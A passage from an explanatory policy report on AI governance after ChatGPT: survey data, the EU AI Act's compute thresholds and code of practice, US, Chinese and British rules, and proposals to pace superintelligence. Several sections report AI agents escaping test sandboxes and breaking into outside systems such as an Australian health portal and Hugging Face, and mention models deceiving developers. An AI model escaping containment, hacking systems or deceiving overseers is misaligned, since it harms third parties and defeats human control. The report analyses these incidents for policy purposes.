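or three percentage points. The rise of 18 points is six times that, so it was not luck. It did not come from a change in the officials' politics either. Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats and made up more of the second sample, which would have lowered the total. Their support rose from 43% to 68%, and that of Democrats from 75% to 84%. Over the same year, the share of officials who expected AI's long-term effects to be negative went from 35% to 55%.

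This shows that opinion changed but not why. Hatz and colleagues had no comparison group of officials who had never heard of ChatGPT, and they say they cannot rule out other influences.

In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. Pew ran the December poll about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and the poll detected no immediate effect on public concern. The rise came over the next eight months, when people had more time to use chatbots and also read many warnings about them.

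The number of legislative mentions was rising well before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI reports that it grew almost tenfold from 2016 to 2023, which implies about 220 mentions in 2016. Growth from there to 1,247 in 2022 averages about 34% a year, and one more year at that rate would have given

1,247 × (1,247 ÷ 220)^(1/6) ≈ 1,665

The actual figure was about 510 higher. By this rough calculation, a little over half of the year's increase was new and the rest continued the old trend. The 2023 total also depends on the counting method. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) counts several mentions in one session as one and gives a total of 1,557 instead of 2,175.

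AI researchers also changed their forecasts. In AI Impacts' surveys, their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved between 2016 and mid-2022, a period that included the release of GPT-3, then moved 13 years earlier by October 2023. Their views on how much priority society should give safety research changed much less after ChatGPT. About 70% wanted more priority in 2023, much as in 2022. About a third wanted "much more" in both years, more than double the share in 2016. This suggests that researchers' concern about safety grew mostly before ChatGPT, and that afterwards they mainly came to expect HLMI sooner.

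### Rival explanations

GPT-4 also came out between the two rounds of every survey above, so its effect can't be separated from ChatGPT's using those surveys, but it can be using monthly press coverage. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counts 748 headlines on ChatGPT and AI in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023, before OpenAI announced GPT-4. The first wave of public attention was therefore due mainly to ChatGPT, though Microsoft's addition of OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February contributed somewhat.

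GPT-4 is a more plausible cause of the change in experts' attention than ChatGPT. Experts already knew about models like the one behind ChatGPT, whereas GPT-4 could do things that earlier models could not, and the pause letter's signatories named it as their threshold. Hinton's and Bengio's accounts show why it is hard to choose one cause. Bengio has traced his change of mind to using ChatGPT in the months after its release. Hinton has pointed to PaLM, a language model that could explain why a joke was funny, which Google announced in April 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

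The researchers' earlier date for HLMI could also be partly due to a change in who was surveyed, since AI Impacts recruited from more publication venues in 2023. If researchers at the added venues were more optimistic about progress, the median would have moved even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing only researchers who published in the original two venues would be a better test than comparing all respondents. Forecasts for most of the narrower tasks in both surveys also moved earlier, but a more optimistic sample would produce that too.

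Some of the new attention began before ChatGPT, with work on what Stanford researchers named "foundation models" in 2021. These are large models that developers train once and then adapt to many purposes, and the researchers warned that a flaw in one would spread to everything built on it. Public interest in generative AI was growing too. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024), an analysis of tweets in 14 languages, dates the first clear rise to April 2022, when OpenAI released DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from descriptions. ChatGPT drew between 10,000 and 100,000 tweets a day, while no earlier tool had drawn more than about 10,000.

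Lobbying is the hardest explanation to test, because much of it happens in private. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety both wanted politicians to worry about AI, and companies wanted a say in any rules. According to Stanford HAI, industry supplied 28% of witnesses at AI hearings in the Congress of 2021 and 2022, 27% in the next one, and 37% in 2025. If companies had created the attention, one might expect that share to have risen as the hearings multiplied. It rose only in 2025, which fits companies responding to attention that already existed. Lobbying probably had more influence on which proposals politicians heard, such as Altman's for licences, than on whether they were interested.

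### What ChatGPT started and what it sped up

Senator Josh Hawley said at the May 2023 hearing that "a year ago we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet reached the public's attention. He was probably right about the year, but without ChatGPT, another chatbot would probably have had a similar effect within a year or so. Google and Anthropic had chatbots that they had not released. GPT-4 also existed when ChatGPT came out, since Altman testified that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving it before its release in March 2023. ChatGPT's release brought the public attention forward and put pressure on OpenAI's rivals, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023.

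Much of the regulation of particular AI uses would have come without ChatGPT. China's rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023, but regulators had published a draft a year earlier. China's rules for generative AI were a much more direct response to chatbots. Regulators drafted them in the spring of 2023 and brought them into force that August. The number of AI laws passed worldwide fell in 2023, which is unsurprising because most bills take longer than a few months to pass. According to Stanford HAI's later counts, American states passed 49 AI-related laws in 2023, 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025. The earlier trend in legislatures suggests that some of that growth would have happened anyway.

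Arguably the clearest change after ChatGPT's release was that national leaders began paying attention to frontier models as a category. Before then, no government had an institute for testing these models, and governments had held no summit on whether they could cause a catastrophe. Specialists had already supplied the ideas, some of them many years earlier, but ChatGPT gave officials a reason to listen and a product they could try before hearing from specialists.

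Increased attention to AI did not always produce lasting policy. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, although Congress continued to study the subject and heard from 102 witnesses that year. European governments had begun debating in 2021 how the EU's planned AI law should treat general-purpose systems, and the release of ChatGPT made it hard to leave those systems out.

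## The first rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed binding rules that any government has written for general-purpose AI models. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere mostly issued guidelines and recommendations. The first draft of the Act, published 19 months before ChatGPT was released, did not mention general-purpose models.

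### From regulating uses to regulating models

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few uses, such as "social scoring" of citizens by governments, and set strict requirements for high-risk systems, including software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Chatbots had to tell people they were talking to a machine. Nearly all other systems, such as spam filters, faced no new requirements.

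Classifying AI systems by use works poorly when one model has thousands of uses, most of them unknown to its developer. If a company with ten employees had built a tool for ranking job applicants on top of an OpenAI model, the draft would have required the company to show that the training data were suitable, although only OpenAI had seen them. If the draft had instead made OpenAI responsible for every possible use, OpenAI would have had to assess the risks of marking exams, guarding borders and running waterworks before releasing the model, even though most people wanted it for writing emails.

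National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, tried both approaches. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the talks, proposed leaving general-purpose systems out of the law unless somebody gave them a purpose it covered. In May 2022 France proposed that their developers should meet some of the high-risk requirements if the systems might be used for high-risk purposes. The Council adopted its final version on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. It kept the French principle but left the Commission to decide later how the requirements would apply. A developer could also avoid the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse.

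The European Parliament, which had time to react to ChatGPT, adopted a position in June 2023 that proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", whatever people used the models for. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and register their models in an EU database. Developers of models that generated text or images would also have to summarise the copyrighted material in their training data.

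That November, France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France hoped Mistral would compete with American developers, and Germany hoped the same of Aleph Alpha. Negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023, after three days of talks. It gave every developer of a general-purpose model a few duties, mostly to share information, and required safety testing only for the most powerful models. The rules for high-risk uses stayed. The maker of the hiring tool still has to follow them, but OpenAI has to give it information about the model.

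According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the Act entered into force in August 2024 and its rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. These rules were not in the first draft, but they took effect before most of the high-risk rules that the draft focused on. Those were originally due in August 2026, and lawmakers have since postponed them.

### What developers have to do

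The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act never uses the term AGI, and its definition does not require any level of ability relative to people, so a model can qualify while being far from AGI.

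"A wide range" is vague, so the Commission adopted guidelines on July 18, 2025, that include a rough test, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ operations, would qualify. A model that only turns speech into text would not, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, because it performs a single task.

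Every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU must

- keep technical documents on how it trained and tested the model, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

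Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Companies with such models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

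### Why the threshold counts operations

There is no test for whether a model poses systemic risk, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. *Article 51* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, is a convenient example, because Meta published the figures. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Using the rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about

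6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

operations, almost four times the threshold. A model of that size passes 10²⁵ after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training. Meta could have done this sum before it switched on a single chip.

The main attraction of compute as a measure is that a company knows how much it will use before the model exists. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met the threshold or will meet it. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until the model exists, and the results depend on which tests people choose and how hard they try. Compute also tracks ability fairly well among models that companies train in similar ways at about the same time. The threshold spares small developers too. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of reaching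 it at tens of millions of euros, which few universities or start-ups can spend on one model.

Compute can still miss capable models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the parameters in use count towards the compute, which comes to

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

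or a third of the threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with further training, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. At the time, o1 was one of the best models in the world.

Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's ability using much less compute. The guidelines partly address this by counting the compute a developer uses to generate training data, but they cannot account for improvements made after training. Software that gives a model better tools, or lets it run longer before answering, can make it much more capable without any more training.

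Over time, a fixed threshold also covers models that are no longer remarkable. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, those of 2026 would be 64 times bigger, at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. A model just above the threshold would then have used less than 1% as much compute as the largest.

The Commission can change the threshold, but whether it should raise or lower it depends on which danger it wants to address. Systemic risk concerns the most advanced models of the day, which suggests raising the threshold as those models improve. But a model that can help somebody make a virus is just as dangerous after better ones come out, and better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. Guarding against a fixed danger would therefore mean lowering the threshold, eventually to an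 amount of computing power that small companies can afford.

The Act partly addresses this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* says includes the training data, the number of users, how much the model can do by itself, and which tools it can use. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. Compute works best here as an easy first filter that helps officials decide which models to examine before anyone has tested them.

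### The code of practice

The Act's safety duties are only a few lines long, and a code of practice published on July 10, 2025 fills in the details. Independent experts wrote the code, with Yoshua Bengio among the chairs, after comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and other groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

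Under the safety chapter, companies must examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A company decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept, tests the model (usually with help from outside evaluators), and sends the AI Office a report before release. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal, but did not tell Australia until September 10. The code would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia, because companies owe these reports to the AI Office and EU countries.

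The safety chapter's greatest weakness is that each company sets its own limits on acceptable risk. The AI Office can object to a lax limit, but it then has to argue with people who know far more about the model.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of this part of the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, which still binds the company.

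The Act itself also mentions loss of control, though only in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law. The recital lists problems of control and of alignment with human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. European rules can therefore apply to some of the dangers people associate with AGI without anyone having to decide whether a model is AGI.

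### The first test of enforcement

For a year, developers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a company to fix a model or take it off the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on sale before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

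The incidents in which AI agents left their tests and broke into other organisations gave the Commission its first major case. Euronews made the Commission's inquiries public in October in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January. The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was studying the replies.

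Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Both companies were running tests, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the law does not cover models used for research before they go on the market. This exemption is a much stronger defence for an unreleased model than for one that was already on sale when the company tested it again. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A company must assess a model's risks before releasing it, and a break-in during testing is fairly good evidence of how thorough that assessment was.

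If the companies' lawyers are right that the Act applies only once a model goes on sale, it has a serious gap for anyone worried about loss of control. A company may have a model with a new ability for months before selling it, and the model can reach the internet during a test as easily as it can from a product.

### Rules outside the EU

Other governments have made different choices about what to require and who should check compliance. Of the measures below, only the White House accord mentions AGI or superintelligence by name.

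| Measure | Binding? | Who checks | Is loss of control mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | The Commission's AI Office | Yes, in a recital and the code of practice |
| US executive order, 2023 | Yes, until January 2025 | The Department of Commerce | Yes, as evading human control |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | The state's emergency office and attorney general | Yes |
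| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | An office in the state's financial regulator | Yes |
| White House accord, 2026 | No | Company staff, boards and auditors they hire | Only as unintended hacking |
| China's measures, 2023 | Yes | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | No |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | No | The institute, if companies give it access | Yes, in its research |

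### The United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was ten times the European one, so Llama 3.1 would not have reached it. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, because a much smaller model of this kind might be dangerous. The order did not give officials the power to stop a release. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term.

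California then passed its own law, SB 53, in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The causes it lists include a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

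Unlike the EU, California explicitly covers danger from models a company uses only internally, and developers must send summaries of those risks to the state. But California counts loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and happened during a test, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the company with $50 billion in revenue could owe the EU 1,500 times as much.

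New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Trump opposes state rules of this kind, and Congress has tried and failed to override them. Meanwhile, the federal government has moved back towards testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements in May 2026 that let it evaluate models before release. An executive order on June 2 called for a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by the August deadline but would not reveal what it contained or who had seen it.

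The strongest federal action in 2026 came from a law that is not specific to AI safety. In June the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Officials who are worried enough can therefore act quickly without an AI law, but companies then have little idea beforehand what will prompt action.

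### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
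- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The "super intelligence" in the accord's name is Trump's preferred term for all AI, not only AI far beyond human ability, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term. Görgen notes that the order defines it as American law already defined artificial intelligence, so a spam filter could qualify as super intelligence.

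Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law, but Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, found that the companies were already taking some of those steps or had promised to.

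The accord became more concrete in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to hire an auditor, form a safety team and announce a schedule for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. A journalist can check these dates, which is an improvement on September, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

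Outside auditors could still be useful, because a company's own safety team may be reluctant to delay a release that its managers want. In finance, companies also choose and pay their auditors, but the auditors follow public standards and regulators can punish them for bad work; the accord provides for neither. Görgen adds that no public authority receives the reports, so an auditor could find a serious problem without the government or the public hearing of it.

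Older laws still apply. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, brought under a Californian computer fraud law. If the plaintiffs win, the prospect of damages may make companies more careful than the accord does. But a lawsuit can only follow harm, and it works poorly for a disaster that costs more than the company could pay.

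### China

China had binding rules before the EU did. Its interim measures for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023, and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawful training data, respect intellectual property, protect users' personal information and prevent banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

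Officials check this in some detail. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers should test a model with at least 2,000 questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The 5% limit prevents a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. Many of the forbidden answers are political, so a model could pass the test and still be very good at hacking.

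China's measures do not use computing power to determine which models they cover, and they exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. They would therefore not cover a very powerful system kept inside a laboratory, and Europe's rules might not either. The measures do not address loss of control, but a non-binding safety framework that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 and expanded in 2025 does. The government first put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, but the country still does not have one.

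### Britain

Britain has no law specifically for general-purpose models, although the government elected in July 2024 promised one for the most powerful. Instead, it relies on the institute it announced at the Bletchley Park summit, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and studies how people might lose control of AI. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

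The institute cannot block a release, fine anyone or force a developer to hand over a model. Companies cooperate partly because it has expertise and access to government secrets, for instance about weapons, that they lack. The government pays its staff, so a developer cannot replace them after a harsh report, whereas it could replace an auditor hired under the American accord. But a developer that expects a harsh report can withhold its next model.

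## Proposals to pace or limit superintelligence

No law in force in December 2026 limits how capable an AI model may become. Since 2023, developers, campaigners and researchers have proposed such limits. Some want to ban superintelligence until scientists know how to control it. Others want to slow development so that safety work can keep up, an approach known in the field as "pacing". A working limit needs something to measure, a level that triggers it, someone to check compliance and a consequence for breaking it. Most proposals leave out at least one of these.

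### An authority, then a ban

In May 2023, six days after Altman testified to the US Senate, he and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries to check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under their proposal, any project above some level of capability or computing power would have to accept inspections and audits, and the authority could restrict how widely the project deployed its AI. Developers might also agree to limit how much the best models improve each year. The founders gave no numbers, and they argued against stopping development altogether because that would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail.

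Demis Hassabis suggested a similar inspectorate in early 2025, along with a shared research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and few countries can enrich it. AI chips can also be counted and are hard to make, but the nuclear comparison is only partly helpful because algorithms are easy to copy.

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, went much further. The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not specify who would judge either condition. To prevent superintelligence from being built, a ban would in practice have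 to restrict systems that are not yet superintelligent.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training, ban dangerous research and verify that members complied. MIRI acknowledges that the treaty would mean giving up some of AI's benefits and America's lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of sensitive information to inspectors, but thinks a race to superintelligence would be worse.

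### Pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. That probably made it easier for senior people at competing companies to sign, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

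Concern about speed extends beyond the companies' staff. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That figure combines two groups that might disagree about every proposal here, since people who want slower progress may strongly oppose a ban.

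In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers have something to study. He thought even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with employee-level access, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

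In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. As summarised in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), the law would let government or licensed testers block both the release of a model and its training inside the company. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety. They would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

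Anthropic adopted a waiting period before any law required it. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time partly to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

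Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days, and six 90-day waits about 18 months. The actual delays would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

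AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer wait, perhaps nine months. Waiting would sacrifice little if AI is improving slowly, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one. The wait matters most during an intelligence explosion, so people who doubt one will happen can support the rule without expecting to give up much. Auditors would still have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

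The project's other options include a temporary pause and a rule on how companies divide their computing power. For example, a company might have to use 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for building better models. Since safety research and ordinary research are hard to tell apart, the company would have to publish most of the code and results from the 25%. It would then gain little by hiding ordinary research in that share, because its competitors could read it.

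The most ambitious option caps risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might set the limit at about 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 0.42

The project admits that its proposed limit, a 1% risk per month, is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The project proposes such a loose limit because it thinks that the United States, acting alone and trying to stay ahead of China, could cut the risk of an AI takeover only from 75% to about 40%. Nobody has the data to measure a 1% monthly risk, so companies would have good reason to dispute the assessors' estimates.

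*AI 2040: Plan A*, the same group's international proposal, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries track 98.5% of AI chips through audited sites, let AI advance quickly in the early 2030s, then pause to work on alignment once models are as capable as human geniuses. Companies later deploy millions of these models, so the plan still allows very capable AI.

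### OpenAI's post of November 30, 2026

Altman and Brockman returned to the subject on November 30, writing that OpenAI would sooner give up on superintelligence than create one that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future", according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They proposed shared limits on how capable AI can be relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold.

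The post does not give a first threshold. The threshold is meant to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but the post does not explain how to decide that. It also does not name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty. The 2023 plan was more complete on compliance, since it at least included inspectors.

OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a leading developer can stop temporarily without an agreement, though stopping after an accident is easier to justify to investors than stopping before one.

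The table compares the main proposals. It includes the demands made by the Future of Life Institute's president in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) because they have the clearest penalties.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Trigger | Who would check | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Frontier projects, and perhaps yearly progress | A level of capability or computing power | An international authority | The authority could restrict deployment |
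| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | None; the ban would start at once | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Aguirre, September 2026 | Unsafe systems and AI that improves itself | Before development and before release | National licensing bodies | Liability, criminal charges for executives, loss of market access |
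| Plan A, 2026 | Computing, with a pause at the level of human geniuses | Reaching that level | The US and China, by tracking chips | The other country should detect it |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Training, release and use in AI research | Capability without matching safety, and each much better model | Government or licensed testers | Testers could block training or release |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Capability relative to people | Thresholds still to be set | Not stated | Not stated |

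### Perplexity as a speedometer

OpenAI's proposed measure is perplexity, which its post calls the "closest approximation of model IQ". Suppose a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. A model that gives every token probability 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A model that gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32 also has a perplexity of 8, because their product is 1/512 and the cube root of that is 1/8. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

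Loss, the average prediction error that pretraining reduces, is the logarithm of perplexity, so either can be calculated from the other. If OpenAI's 2020 scaling result still held, ten times the computing power would lower a perplexity of 8 to about 6.4.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for basing limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. He argues that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large amount of text. He published OpenAI's own scores, although they help competitors see where the company stands. Perplexity also has an advantage over the computing thresholds in current laws because it reflects improvements in prediction that come from better algorithms.

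The main problem with a limit based on perplexity is that it misses gains made after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before answering. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress.

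Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and published Anthropic's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

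Kaplan also expects companies to get around such a limit. A ceiling would give developers a reason to seek worse scores, and he thinks they could easily change training to worsen the measured loss without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce behaviour people did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

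Comparisons between companies raise a smaller problem, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with a perplexity of 8, and another splits it into 200 longer tokens. If both give the whole passage the same probability, the second model's perplexity is

8^(250/200) ≈ 13.5

It looks much worse although it predicts the passage equally well. Measuring perplexity per character would fix this, as long as everyone used the same secret test text.

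Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit would slow progress. Among reasoning models with public parameters, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best such models improved overall, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. If the same ratio held at the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years under a limit, with a range of 1.3 to 2.9. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over directly, because companies facing a limit would put more effort into the methods it still allowed.

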